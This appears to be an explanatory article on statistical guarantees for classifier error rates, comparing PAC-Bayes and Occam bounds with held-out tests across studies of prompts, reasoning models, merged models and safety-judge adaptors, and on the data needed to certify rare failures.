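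With randomised surrogates, the upper limits on the original network's classification error at 99% confidence were 4.8% on MNIST and 28.1% on CIFAR-10, compared with test errors of 0.5% and 5.8%. With compressed surrogates, the limits were 3.5% and 35.1%. Each limit is based on the sum of the surrogate's error and its rate of disagreement with the original, so the limit must be well above the original's error if the surrogate is much worse. On CIFAR-10, the randomised surrogate had a test error of 11.3%, so it had to disagree with the original on at least 5.5% of images, and the sum could not fall below 16.8% even with unlimited data. The lowest limits in the paper, 1.8% and 17.4%, came from surrogates trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, without any PAC-Bayes bound.

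*Escaping Parameter Space* bounds a network's failure rate without using PAC-Bayes. Göring and colleagues divide the training data into five parts and train a network on four of them. For each image in the fifth part, they find the training images that the network represents most similarly and take a vote of their labels. The bound is the sum of three rates: how often this vote is wrong, how often it disagrees with the network, and how often that network disagrees with the one trained on all the data. They measure the last rate on unlabelled images.

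For an unmodified network on CIFAR-10, this gave a limit of 12.4%, compared with a test error of 4.3%. On CIFAR-100, the limit was 44.6% and the test error was 19.4%. The vote helps diagnose why a network succeeds or fails, but it isn't necessary for a certificate. The fifth part was held out when the network was trained on the other four, so counting the network's own errors on that part would replace the first two terms with a single term that is never larger.

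### Prompts and reasoning models

Choosing a prompt requires learning much less than training a network's weights. A developer who adapts a language model only by choosing its instructions can treat the model as fixed, so the bound includes a penalty only for the prompt's text. Akinwande and colleagues introduced this method in 2023, using as the prior a second language model that assigns higher probabilities to natural phrasings. With thousands of labelled images, their bounds were often within a few percentage points of the test error.

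In *Prompts Generalize with Low Data*, Madras, Safyan and Zhang (2025) tried the method with far fewer examples. They searched for a prompt that would make Gemini 2.0 Flash, a Google model, detect hate speech in online comments. They told the prior model the task before computing each prompt's probability. The best prompt was "Is this hate speech?", which had a probability of e^(−17.4), equivalent to a 25-bit description. It misclassified 13.1% of the 160 training comments and 11.2% of the test comments. Their upper bound on its error rate was 46.8% at 90% confidence.

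That limit is barely below the 50% error rate of random guessing, and Madras and colleagues acknowledge that it may be too high to be useful. Part of the looseness comes from their formula, since solving the kl form numerically with the same figures gives about 37%. Most of the rest comes from using only 160 examples. When they optimised the prompt for accuracy alone, the search produced a long sentence listing race, religion and other characteristics. With this prompt, training error fell to 8.7%, but test error was 14.1% and the limit was above 100%.

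In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) bound how often a model solves a task, which is closer to what users care about. In this kind of training, a language model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training reinforces whatever led to correct ones. Zhu and colleagues used problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million in each area.

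A language model picks its words partly at random, so the same problem can lead to a right answer once and a wrong one the next time. To apply a compression bound, they treat the random numbers as part of the input, which makes the model an ordinary function of the problem and the random numbers. They also had to make the trained change very small:

1. They trained a "teacher", an adapted version of the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, without worrying about its size.
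2. They trained a "student" to imitate it. The student starts from the same base model and can change it only through a very short list of numbers.
3. They rounded each of those numbers to one of five values and encoded the result.

The reported penalties for three of the domains imply that the encoded change is roughly a kilobyte. The student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy. At 95% confidence, the lower limit on its accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. This shows that training improved the model on new problems from the same source. The guarantee covers only the compressed student, not the teacher.

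The results for prompts and for reasoning models both require the pretrained model to be independent of the examples used to compute the bound. The hate speech comments and many of the training problems come from public datasets, some several years old, and could have been in the pretraining data. If so, the pretrained model is partly fitted to those examples, and the stated confidence no longer follows from the theorem.

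### Why a non-vacuous bound can be too loose

"Non-vacuous" only means better than guessing, which is a low standard for anyone who needs a reliable classifier. *Bound to Disagree* gives an upper bound of 0.152 on the loss of a version of GPT-2 that classifies product reviews, using a loss that can never exceed 0.18. The model's test loss was 0.010, so the bound, though non-vacuous, would also hold for a model with fifteen times the loss.

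Randomising the weights makes the bound looser, because a wide Q makes more training errors and a narrow Q has a higher divergence. In Dziugaite and Roy's example, the training error was 0.1% after ordinary training and 2.8% for the randomised network. No bound for that Q can be lower than 2.8%, however many examples there are. Göring and colleagues found that adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of only 0.01 to the weights reduced one network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 67%. For a network this sensitive, Q must be narrow, so the divergence is large.

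The divergence is a serious obstacle even when Q makes no training errors. The limit is then approximately

(KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / m

With 55,000 examples and 95% confidence, certifying a true error of 0.1% requires a divergence of at most 46 nats, or about 66 bits. Dziugaite and Roy's network had a divergence of 7,400 bits. To certify the same error with a divergence that large, a developer would need more than five million examples, all classified correctly.

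Zhu and colleagues use a square-root bound, whose penalty doesn't shrink when failures are rare. The limit on the failure rate would still be about 6% to 11% for a student of the same size that solved every problem. To save computation, they also estimate training accuracy from 4,096 problems, which alone adds 2.2 percentage points to the limit.

A loose bound can also rank networks wrongly. Of Dziugaite and Roy's six networks, the one with the lowest test error after randomisation (3.2%) had a bound of 20.1%, while another with a test error of 3.4% had a bound of 16.1%. The bounds differ mainly because the divergences differ, so the network with the lowest bound is not necessarily the most reliable.

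If only one message in a hundred is harmful, a filter that lets every message through has an error rate of 1%. An upper bound of 2.3% on the error rate, which would match the best PAC-Bayes result on MNIST, therefore would not guarantee that a filter catches any harmful messages.

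## Is a training-data bound ever tighter than a held-out test?

A developer with a fixed number of labelled examples can hold some out for a test, which leaves fewer for training, or train on all of them and compute a bound that includes a penalty for complexity. Which method gives the tighter bound on the failure rate depends mainly on how many examples the test would use and how many bits it takes to describe the classifier.

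### The break-even point

Suppose the developer has m examples and would hold out a share h of them. In the Chernoff form, a test on those hm examples limits the divergence between observed error and true error to ln(1/δ)/(hm). An Occam bound on all m examples, for a classifier with an L-bit description, limits it to (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m. If the observed error rates are the same, the training-data bound is lower exactly when

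L · ln 2 < ln(1/δ) · (1/h − 1)

At 95% confidence, this gives:

| Share held out for the test | Longest description for which the training-data bound is lower |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 bits |
| 20% | 17 bits |
| 10% | 38 bits |
| 5% | 82 bits |
| 1% | 427 bits |

The number of examples cancels out of the comparison, so collecting more data does not by itself favor either method. The ten-leaf decision tree described earlier takes 68 bits to describe, so its Occam bound is tighter than a held-out test's only if the developer would have held out less than 6% of the data.

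Training error is usually lower than the error on fresh examples, which lowers the training-data bound. Holding out examples for a test leaves fewer for training, so the classifier tends to make more errors and the test bound rises. Both effects are largest when examples are scarce, so most direct comparisons use small datasets.

### Decision trees and support vector machines

Langford made two of the early comparisons. For decision trees, he compared the microchoice version of the Occam bound, with all the data used for training, to a test bound from an 80/20 split. The Occam bound was sometimes lower on the smaller of the 13 datasets. Trees grown from few examples tend to be small, so they have short descriptions, and holding out a fifth of the data probably also does more harm when the dataset is small.

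His other comparison used support vector machines on eight datasets with 145 to 1,428 examples, split 70/30. The training-data bound was a PAC-Bayes bound for a randomised version of the classifier. The prior is a Gaussian over weight vectors, centred at zero, and Q is the same Gaussian shifted a distance μ along the trained weight vector. The divergence between the two is μ²/2, however many features there are. A larger μ makes the randomised classifier behave more like the trained one but also raises the penalty.

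Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021) report in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?* that test bounds did better than PAC-Bayes bounds on datasets with about 145 examples. Langford's formula shows why PAC-Bayes has difficulty at that size. For its bound to match one from a test on 30% of 145 examples, at 95% confidence and with the same observed error, μ can be at most about 2. The randomised classifier then misclassifies 2.3% of examples even when they point exactly along the learned direction, which gives the largest possible margin. On correctly classified examples with a normalised margin of 0.3, it errs 27% of the time.

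### Thirty examples, with everything tuned

Foong and colleagues wanted to know how tight the bounds could be in principle, so they tuned everything they could. They used artificial tasks, each with 30 or 60 points on a line, classified by whether a smooth random curve was above or below zero. They trained neural networks on 80,000 such tasks to turn a dataset into a prior and a posterior with the lowest possible PAC-Bayes bound, and trained another learner for the test bounds. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new tasks at 90% confidence. For both methods, they varied the share of examples used for the first stage, which was choosing the prior for the PAC-Bayes bounds and training the classifier for the test bounds.

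The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly lower than any Chernoff test bound, but the exact binomial test bound gave the lowest limits overall, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. With 30 examples, that split leaves 18 for testing, and the choice of formula matters a great deal at this size. One error in those 18 gives an exact limit of 19.9% and a Chernoff limit of 24.4%.

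The classifier with the lowest certificate had roughly double the true error of the PAC-Bayes classifier that used the same 40% for its prior, because the PAC-Bayes classifier also learned from the other 60%. A developer with so few examples may have to choose between a more accurate classifier and one with a lower certificate.

Foong and colleagues also proved a limit on the standard way of deriving PAC-Bayes bounds. Most PAC-Bayes bounds are special cases of one theorem, in which Δ can be any convex measure of the difference between two error rates:

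Δ(training error of Q, true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(I_Δ(m)/δ)) / m

Here I_Δ(m) is the largest average that e^(mΔ) can have when the errors follow a binomial distribution. Choosing kl for Δ gives the PAC-Bayes theorem of the previous section, where I_Δ(m) is at most 2√m. With 30 examples, ln(2√m) is 2.4, more than the 2.3 that 90% confidence adds.

A different Δ might seem to avoid this cost. A Δ that reacts more strongly to a gap between the two error rates would give a lower limit if the right-hand side stayed the same. But the proof shows that Δ can never exceed kl by more than ln(I_Δ(m))/m, which is exactly what the choice of Δ adds on the right. No choice can therefore produce a limit below the one given by

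kl(training error of Q ‖ true error of Q) ≤ (KL(Q ‖ P) + ln(1/δ)) / m

If Q equals P, the divergence is zero and this formula is the Chernoff test bound. The exact binomial bound is lower, so a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial bound when Q equals P would need a different kind of proof. Q differed from P in the experiment, so the theorem does not rule out a lower PAC-Bayes limit there, but it identifies an extra source of looseness that a PAC-Bayes bound must offset. Foong and colleagues leave open whether the formula with only ln(1/δ) is itself a valid bound, a question that dates back to Langford's doctoral thesis. The Occam bound does not have this extra looseness, because its proof applies the exact binomial tail to each classifier separately.

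### Self-certified networks

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021) reached a more favorable conclusion about PAC-Bayes in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*. They call learning "self-certified" if it uses all the available data both to train a predictor and to compute a tight certificate for it. They trained small randomised networks on four public datasets, with 3,751 to 11,183 examples, and repeated the experiment after deleting up to 98% of the data. For comparison, they trained competing networks on 90% of the remaining data and tested them on the other 10%.

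With at least 75% of the data deleted, the PAC-Bayes bounds were clearly lower than the Chernoff and exact test bounds. The differences were biggest on the two smallest datasets, which were cut to 92 and 75 examples. There the test bounds were between 70% and 80%, while the PAC-Bayes bounds were below 20% on one and below 50% on the other. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues conclude that self-certified learning has been achieved when data are scarce.

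That conclusion depends heavily on holding out only 10% of the data. A tenth of 92 examples is nine, and even a perfect score on those would give an upper limit of 31% on the failure rate at the confidence they used. Foong and colleagues found the best test bounds with 60% held out. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to the training methods and to the difference between real and artificial data. They add that holding out 20% gave similar results, but 20% of 92 is only 18 examples.

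The PAC-Bayes bound also had a small unfair advantage. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues tried several ways of dividing the data between the prior and the certificate, then kept the one with the lowest certificate. A valid bound would divide δ among these options, but they used the full δ for each. With four options, 46 examples for the certificate, no errors and no divergence, dividing δ would raise the limit from about 13% to 15%.

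### Merged models

Model merging can build a large classifier for a new task by combining the weights of several networks already trained for other tasks, so it may need to learn only one number per network. In *Model Merging is Secretly Certifiable*, Kim, Gouk and colleagues (2025) used this to certify large models with 100 labelled examples.

For image classification, Kim and colleagues merged seven versions of a network with about 88 million parameters. One merging method, trained to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound, gave an upper limit on the error rate of 34.5% for handwritten digits, where the test error was 14.9%, and 77.6% for traffic signs, where the test error was 64.5%. They also compared two ways of using the data. The PAC-Bayes approach used half to choose a prior and the rest to choose the posterior and compute the bound, while the held-out approach used half for training and half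 for testing. The PAC-Bayes approach usually gave the lower limit.

However, they describe the test bound in its Chernoff form, which is noticeably higher than the exact form for such small tests. If a merged model made seven errors on 50 held-out digits, the Chernoff limit would be 30.4% and the exact limit 26.7%, both at 97.5% confidence. Either would be lower than the 34.5% that PAC-Bayes gave for all 100 examples. Giving up 50 training examples may do little harm when there are only seven numbers to learn.

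Kim and colleagues also merged versions of Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, and reported limits below 100% on 15 reasoning tasks. As a baseline they used the unmodified model. Since no one adapted it to these tasks, all 100 examples can serve as a test set for it. Their figures for the baseline match the PAC-Bayes formula with a divergence of zero, which includes an unnecessary ln m. The exact binomial bound changes the comparison on three tasks:

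| Task | Merged model, PAC-Bayes | Unmodified model, their bound | Unmodified model, exact binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word order of adjectives | 35.7% | 40.2% | 30.3% |
| True-or-false expressions | 36.8% | 37.9% | 28.1% |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | 42.9% | 47.0% | 36.8% |

On these tasks the unmodified model got the lower certificate. These were also the only two-choice tasks where the merged model's limit was below 50%, the error rate of guessing. On the other 12 tasks the merged model still did better, sometimes by a wide margin, but partly because the unmodified model did extremely badly. The unmodified model was wrong on all 100 examples of one two-choice task, which suggests that it did not answer in the required format.

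### Safety judges with 80-bit adaptors

The largest comparison so far uses language models that judge whether another model's output is safe. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, started from five such judges, versions of Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard with up to eight billion parameters. Companies often need to adapt a judge to their own safety rules. The original judge is fixed in advance, so the bound includes a penalty only for describing the changes made to adapt it.

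The standard way to make a small change is LoRA, which freezes the original weights and adds a product of two narrow matrices to each weight matrix. Describing even this change takes between 0.8 million and 28 million bits after compression. For the study's largest training set, which has 300,567 examples, the description is still longer than the list of labels, so the bound is vacuous.

Lamb and colleagues therefore used a far smaller kind of adaptor, called LoRA-GT. Its smallest form has one trained number per layer, which sets how far that layer's weights move in directions fixed before training. After training, they round each number to −1, 0 or 1 times a common scale. For the 8-billion-parameter Llama Guard, the 32 layers take 64 bits and the scale takes 16, for a total of 80. An earlier version stored a separate scale for every layer and took 576 bits in total. The certificate also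 includes a few bits for the random seed, the length of the description and the choice of settings.

They trained and certified each judge on the same examples, using four public benchmarks. Egida consists of models' responses to attempts to get around their safety training, OpenAI Moderation of user prompts, Aegis 2.0 of prompts with responses, and BeaverTails of responses to questions. The table gives the range over the five judges, with certificates at 95% confidence:

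| Benchmark | Training examples | Certificate, LoRA-GT | Test error, LoRA-GT | Test error, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0–39.5% | 14.3–20.4% | 8.7–11.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 25.8–30.5% | 13.4–20.2% | 8.0–11.6% |
| Aegis 2.0 | 28,984 | 17.8–32.2% | 13.9–28.2% | 10.6–11.8% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9–22.6% | 16.2–21.3% | 14.0–14.6% |

On BeaverTails, the certificates are only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points above the test error, which is very tight for a bound from training data. They also apply to the judge a company would deploy, which has no random weights. Lamb and colleagues obtained similar results for the Brier score, the average squared difference between the judge's predicted probability and the correct label.

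The best degree of rounding depended on the amount of data. Rounding to two bits gave the lowest certificates on average on the two small benchmarks, because the shorter description lowered the certificate more than the extra errors raised it. Four bits was better on the two large benchmarks.

Lamb and colleagues then compared these certificates with test bounds, holding out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data. When the held-out share was very small, the PAC-Bayes certificates were lower, by up to 27 percentage points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The test bounds became lower when about 10% of the data was held out on those two benchmarks, and about 1% on Aegis. On BeaverTails, the two methods stayed within three points of each other.

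These results fit the break-even formula reasonably well. For an 80-bit description, the formula puts the crossing point at 5%, between the 1% and 10% marks. On Aegis, the best adaptors had two or four numbers per layer at four bits each. That comes to several hundred bits for the larger judges, which puts the crossing point near 1%. The PAC-Bayes certificates gave tighter bounds than held-out tests mainly when the tests were about as small as 1% of Egida, which is only eight examples. Few developers would rely on a test of that size.

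The bound from the benchmark's own test examples is also tighter than the one from its training data. Egida has 196 test examples, and the certified Qwen3Guard judge with four billion parameters misclassified 34 of them. These examples were not used to choose the judge's adaptor, so the exact binomial bound applies and gives 22.4%. The certificate computed from the 792 training examples was 36.1%. Lamb and colleagues used a PAC-Bayes formula for their certificates. Because the judge has no randomness, the exact Occam bound is also valid, but using it would lower the Egida certificates by only about one percentage point.

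### Scarce labels and better judges

Lamb and colleagues give two main reasons for preferring bounds from training data. Labels for safety data are scarce, and a developer who needs no held-out set can train on all of them. They also argue that a test doesn't explain why a classifier generalises. An adaptor of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same test bound if they make the same number of test errors, but their PAC-Bayes certificates differ.

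A test bound has no complexity penalty and works for any model, so treating the two adaptors alike is an advantage for someone who only needs a certificate. On BeaverTails, the larger Llama Guard model, tuned with ordinary LoRA, had a test error of 14.0% on 33,396 examples. The binomial bound puts its true error below 15%, even after allowing for choosing the best of a dozen settings on those same examples. This limit is lower than every PAC-Bayes certificate for the error rate in the study. Although its own PAC-Bayes certificate is vacuous, this judge makes fewer test errors on BeaverTails than any of the LoRA-GT judges.

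The evidence for better insight is also weak. Shorter descriptions went with lower certificates almost without exception, but the description length is part of the formula. They did not go with lower error. Ordinary LoRA had by far the longest descriptions and the lowest test errors on all four benchmarks. (Lamb and colleagues reported its best setting on the test data, which flatters it slightly.)

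Choosing an adaptor by its certificate can therefore lead to a worse judge. One experiment with the smaller Llama Guard model compared choosing among nine settings by certificate with choosing by error on a held-out 10% of the data. On Egida, the adaptor chosen by certificate had a test error of 20.4% and a certificate of 39.4%, while the one chosen by held-out error had a test error of 16.8% and a certificate of 56.8%. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the test errors were similar, at 21.7% when choosing by certificate and 20.9% when choosing by held-out error.

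Data scarcity is the better argument for a training-data bound, and it applies when training on the last few percent of the data noticeably improves the classifier. If a developer tests a classifier trained on 90% of the data and then deploys one trained on all of it, the test bound does not cover the deployed classifier unless the developer also bounds how often the two disagree, as in the surrogate method of *Bound to Disagree*.

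### Using both kinds of evidence

A developer who trains a classifier on 80% of the data can use both its training error and its test error to bound its failure rate. The simplest method is to compute each bound with δ/2 instead of δ and report the lower one, which is valid at confidence 1−δ by the union bound. However, the result is never lower than the smaller of the two bounds computed with δ, even when the training and test results support the same conclusion.

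Langford (2002), in *Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds*, proposed a method that can be. For each candidate true error p, it computes two numbers:

- The first is the binomial tail for the test result, the probability of so few test errors if the true error were p.
- The second is the smallest δ at which the training-data bound would rule out p. For the Occam bound, this is the binomial tail for the training errors divided by the prior weight P(c), or 1 if that is larger.

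If p is the true error, each number is below any given level u with probability at most u. Because the test examples are also independent of the training examples, the product of the two numbers is at most t with probability at most t − t · ln t, which is the exact probability for two independent numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Setting t − t · ln t equal to δ gives t = 0.0087 when δ is 5%. The combined bound is the largest p for which the product is above t.

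Suppose a classifier makes no errors on 800 training examples or on 200 test examples. With a 12-bit description, the combination beats both of its parts. With a description so long that the training-data bound is vacuous, it does worse than the test alone:

| Method | 12-bit description | Very long description |
|---|---|---|
| Test bound alone | 1.49% | 1.49% |
| Occam bound alone | 1.40% | vacuous |
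| Lower of the two, with δ/2 each | 1.49% | 1.83% |
| Langford's combined bound | 1.30% | 2.34% |

Langford describes the combined bound as never much worse than the lower of the two and sometimes better than both. "Never much worse" understates the difference when errors are rare, since 2.34% is more than 50% higher than 1.49%. With more errors, the relative increase is smaller because the penalty affects only the margin above the observed error rate.

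Training on all 1,000 examples would lower the limit further, to 1.1%, if the classifier again had a 12-bit description and made no errors. But the developer would have to give up the test set before knowing how long the description would be. Langford combines the bounds because developers can rarely predict whether a training-data bound will be tight enough to be useful.

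## How much data does it take to certify a rare failure?

With 1,000 labelled examples, even a perfect test result shows only that a classifier fails less than about once in 330 uses. Many users need far lower failure rates. By the rule of three, certifying a failure rate p at 95% confidence takes about 3/p error-free examples, and more if the test finds errors:

| Failure rate to certify | No errors | One error | Two errors | Three errors |
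|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 773 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,742 | 6,294 | 7,752 |
| 1 in a million | 3.0 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million | 7.8 million |
| 1 in a billion | 3.0 billion | 4.7 billion | 6.3 billion | 7.8 billion |

Allowing one error raises the required number of examples by about 58%, and allowing three raises it by about 159%, whatever the target failure rate. Before the test begins, the tester has to decide how many errors to allow. Suppose a tester plans for 2,995 examples, finds one error, and then extends the test to 4,742, hoping to find no more. A classifier with a true error rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would pass at one of these two stages 7.6% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

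A computer can classify three million messages quickly, but people usually have to supply the correct labels. At half a minute per message, labelling three million takes 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person.

### Why no other method needs fewer examples

These numbers come from one particular method, the binomial bound. But no method that relies only on i.i.d. sampling can do better. Suppose a method takes n labelled messages and returns a classifier with an upper limit on its true error, and this limit is correct with confidence 1−δ for every possible distribution. The method can train on all the messages, test on some of them, or do both. Now compare two worlds:

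1. In the first world, the method produces a classifier that makes no errors.
2. The second world has the same messages with the same probabilities, but the correct labels are the opposite on some region R. The messages in R have a total probability of p.

A sample of n messages misses R with probability (1−p)^n. Samples that miss R look the same and are equally likely in both worlds, so the method returns the same classifier and the same limit. In the second world, that classifier is wrong on every message in R, so its true error is p and any limit below p is false.

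If the method always gives a limit below p in the first world, it gives a false one in the second world with probability at least (1−p)^n. This probability can't exceed δ, so

(1−p)^n ≤ δ, which means n must be at least about ln(1/δ)/p

At 95% confidence this is 3/p, the size of the error-free test.

A method with fewer examples can still occasionally give a limit below p. Suppose messages come in a huge number of equally rare kinds, and R is a random selection of them. Any particular sample then contains no messages from R with probability of about (1−p)^n. In the first world, where the classifier is perfect, the method's chance of giving a limit below p is therefore at most δ/(1−p)^n. With 1,000 messages, a p of 1 in 1,000 and a δ of 5%, this chance is at most 14%.

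The argument doesn't depend on how the method uses the sample, so it applies to training data as well as test data. Unlabelled messages don't help, because both worlds contain the same messages. The method can't avoid the problem by hedging its answers on R either, because a classifier's errors on R in the two worlds always add up to p. Its true error is therefore at least p/2 in one of them.

Methods that use additional assumptions or access to the system can need fewer examples. For example, in *How Often Does Your Program Fail?*, Ray and Thakkar (2026) cut the number of test runs by up to a factor of 100 by analysing a program's structure.

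### What each bit of description costs

A bound computed from training data needs still more examples, because it also has to allow for the choice of classifier. For a classifier with an L-bit description and no training errors, the Occam bound requires about

n = (L · ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / p

examples. Each bit adds about 693 examples if the target is 1 in 1,000, and 693,000 if it is 1 in a million. For the 80-bit adaptors that Lamb and colleagues trained for safety judges, the bound is about 58/n instead of 3/n. A developer could hold out a twentieth of the data, find no errors on it, and get practically the same limit. With longer descriptions, the difference is enormous:

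| Data used for the bound | Error-free examples for 1 in 1,000 | Error-free examples for 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test, any classifier | 3,000 | 3 million |
| Training data, 80 bits | 58,000 | 58 million |
| Training data, 8,000 bits (one kilobyte) | 5.5 million | 5.5 billion |
| Training data, 800,000 bits | 555 million | 555 billion |

The last row corresponds to about the size of the smallest ordinary LoRA adaptor in the same study. The largest training set in that study had only about 300,000 examples.

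Certifying rare failures therefore generally requires held-out data. The developer needs thousands or millions of labelled examples in any case, and with that many, holding 5% out of training usually does little harm.

The exception is when the classifier has a very short description and labelled data is very scarce. Suppose a developer has 10,000 labelled examples and wants to certify a failure rate of at most 1 in 1,000. A held-out test would take 3,000 of those examples away from training. If training only chooses among 1,024 settings listed in advance, the choice takes ten bits to describe, and the Occam bound can certify that rate while all 10,000 examples are used for training, provided that the classifier makes no errors on them. If the choice took eleven bits, the bound would be above 1 in 1,000.

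### The chance of passing the test

A classifier can meet the required error rate and still fail the certification test. Suppose its true error is 1 in 2,000, half the rate its developer wants to certify. It has only a 22% chance of classifying 2,995 examples without an error. To have a 95% chance of passing, it would need a true error of about 1 in 58,000.

A longer test that allows some errors is fairer to good classifiers. Both tests below certify a true error of at most 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence:

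| True error | Chance of passing: 2,995 examples, no errors allowed | Chance of passing: 19,440 examples, up to 12 errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | 5% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 22% | 82% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 55% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | over 99.9% |

*Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang et al., 2026) defines a certificate's "availability" as the chance of passing it. The paper studies systems that act only when a prediction looks reliable enough, such as a moderation filter that either blocks a comment automatically or leaves it alone. An operator may want a separate certificate for each of J categories of comment, with 95% confidence that all of them are valid. Dividing the 5% equally under the union bound gives each category a δ of 5%/J.

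In their main example, the system has to show that at most 10% of its actions in each category are wrong, and the true figure is 5%. For an 80% chance of passing in any one category, the numbers are:

| Categories | Examples needed in each | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 179 | 179 |
| 5 | 287 | 1,435 |
| 50 | 450 | 22,500 |
| 500 | 600 | 300,000 |

Dividing δ among more categories modestly increases the number of examples each one needs. The gap between the true error and the target matters much more. If the true error is 9% instead of 5%, each of 50 categories needs 13,407 examples instead of 450. The uncertainty in a measured error rate shrinks only with the square root of the sample size, so a gap one fifth as wide requires at least 25 times as many examples.

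Priye and colleagues also measured how much of a system's output a certificate could cover when data were limited. One system was a language model that calls software tools and gets 83% of its calls right. If 70% of the calls it made had to be correct, the certificate could cover all of them. At 90%, it covered only 17% of calls, or 9% if each of four kinds of tool needed its own certificate. For a recommendation system with the same 90% target, coverage was 32%, and it fell to 4% with separate certificates for 18 film genres.

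These targets allow one action in ten to be wrong. A target of 1 in 1,000 would need about a hundred times as many examples for the same chance of passing, if the true error were again half the target.

### Lessons from safety-critical software

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered an aircraft system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. A system that just meets this limit runs for an average of ten billion hours before failing. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years on average with one copy on test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli add that budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

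The requirement itself was reasonable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that one catastrophic failure per billion hours still means about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. Their Bayesian analysis of testing reached a similar conclusion. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the failure rate, a system that has run for t hours without failing has an even chance of running for another t. So for even odds of a billion more hours without failure, the system must already have run for a billion hours without failing. After a test of only 1,000 hours, an observer can expect a million more without failure only if they already believed something close to that before the test.

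Fixing each fault that testing reveals doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini examined failure data from a command and control system whose developers did this. Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up early, leaving those that rarely cause failures. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation.

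Another idea is to combine several imperfect systems. If two filters each missed one harmful message in 1,000, and their misses were independent, both would miss only one in a million. A developer could then test each filter on a few thousand harmful messages instead of the pair on millions. But Littlewood and Strigini report experiments in which combining separately written versions of a program improved reliability much less than independence would imply. Some inputs are harder than others, so an input that causes one version to fail is more likely to make another fail. Butler and Finelli add that testing can't establish independence at such low failure rates, because the tests would take as long as testing the combined system.

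### When the labels are wrong

Faster computers have since removed part of the difficulty. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, observe that engineers can now easily simulate very long tests, so other doubts matter more. One is whether the "test oracle", the procedure that decides if an output is correct, is reliable. For a classifier, the oracle is usually the set of labels.

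Suppose annotators mislabel one message in 1,000 at random. A perfect classifier would then appear to make errors at that rate, and would have only a 5% chance of showing no errors on a test of 2,995 messages. On three million messages, it would appear to make about 3,000 errors.

Wrong labels can also hide errors. A classifier trained on the same annotators' work may learn their habits, including their mistakes. If it agrees with every label on the test set, it still errs wherever the labels are wrong. The only general guarantee is

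true error against correct labels ≤ rate of disagreement with the labels + share of labels that are wrong

If up to 0.5% of labels may be wrong, no test against those labels alone can certify a true error below 0.5%, however many examples it has.

Reviewing the apparent errors by hand, as the HaloGuard team did, helps with only one of these problems. Correcting wrong labels lowers the measured error rate, but the reviewers check only messages where the classifier and the label disagree, so they can't find cases where both are wrong. To certify that fewer than one label in a million is wrong, a reviewer who never makes mistakes would have to check about three million labels and find no errors.

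Asking several annotators to label each message reduces random errors. It helps less with messages that are hard to judge, because the annotators may all make the same mistake, much as several versions of a program fail on the same difficult inputs.

### When the important class is rare

The sample sizes in the first table include only examples of the kind the certificate covers. To certify that a filter misses at most one harmful message in 1,000, a tester needs about 3,000 harmful messages, and the filter must catch all of them. If one message in 100 is harmful, the tester has to label about 300,000 random messages to find that many. If one in 10,000 is harmful, the tester has to label about 30 million, which would take one person about 125 years of full-time work at half a minute per message.

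Harmful messages that the operator has already found make a biased test set, because the operator found many of them when the filter flagged them. The set therefore leaves out many of the messages the filter missed. A filter tested only on messages that it had flagged would get a perfect score.

The number of relevant examples in a random sample is also uncertain. In an example from Priye and colleagues, a category accounts for half of all cases, and 29 error-free examples of it are enough to certify an error rate of at most 10%. A sample of 58 contains 29 examples of that category on average, but it contains at least 29 only 55% of the time. In the other 45% of samples, even a perfect classifier cannot be certified.

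### Driverless cars

The same arithmetic applies to driving, with miles in place of examples. There are roughly 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles Americans drive. In 2016 the research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death before it could show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher.

Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, has now driven that far. Its cars had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*. The company adds about 50 million miles a quarter, as El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports, so it probably passed 275 million in July.

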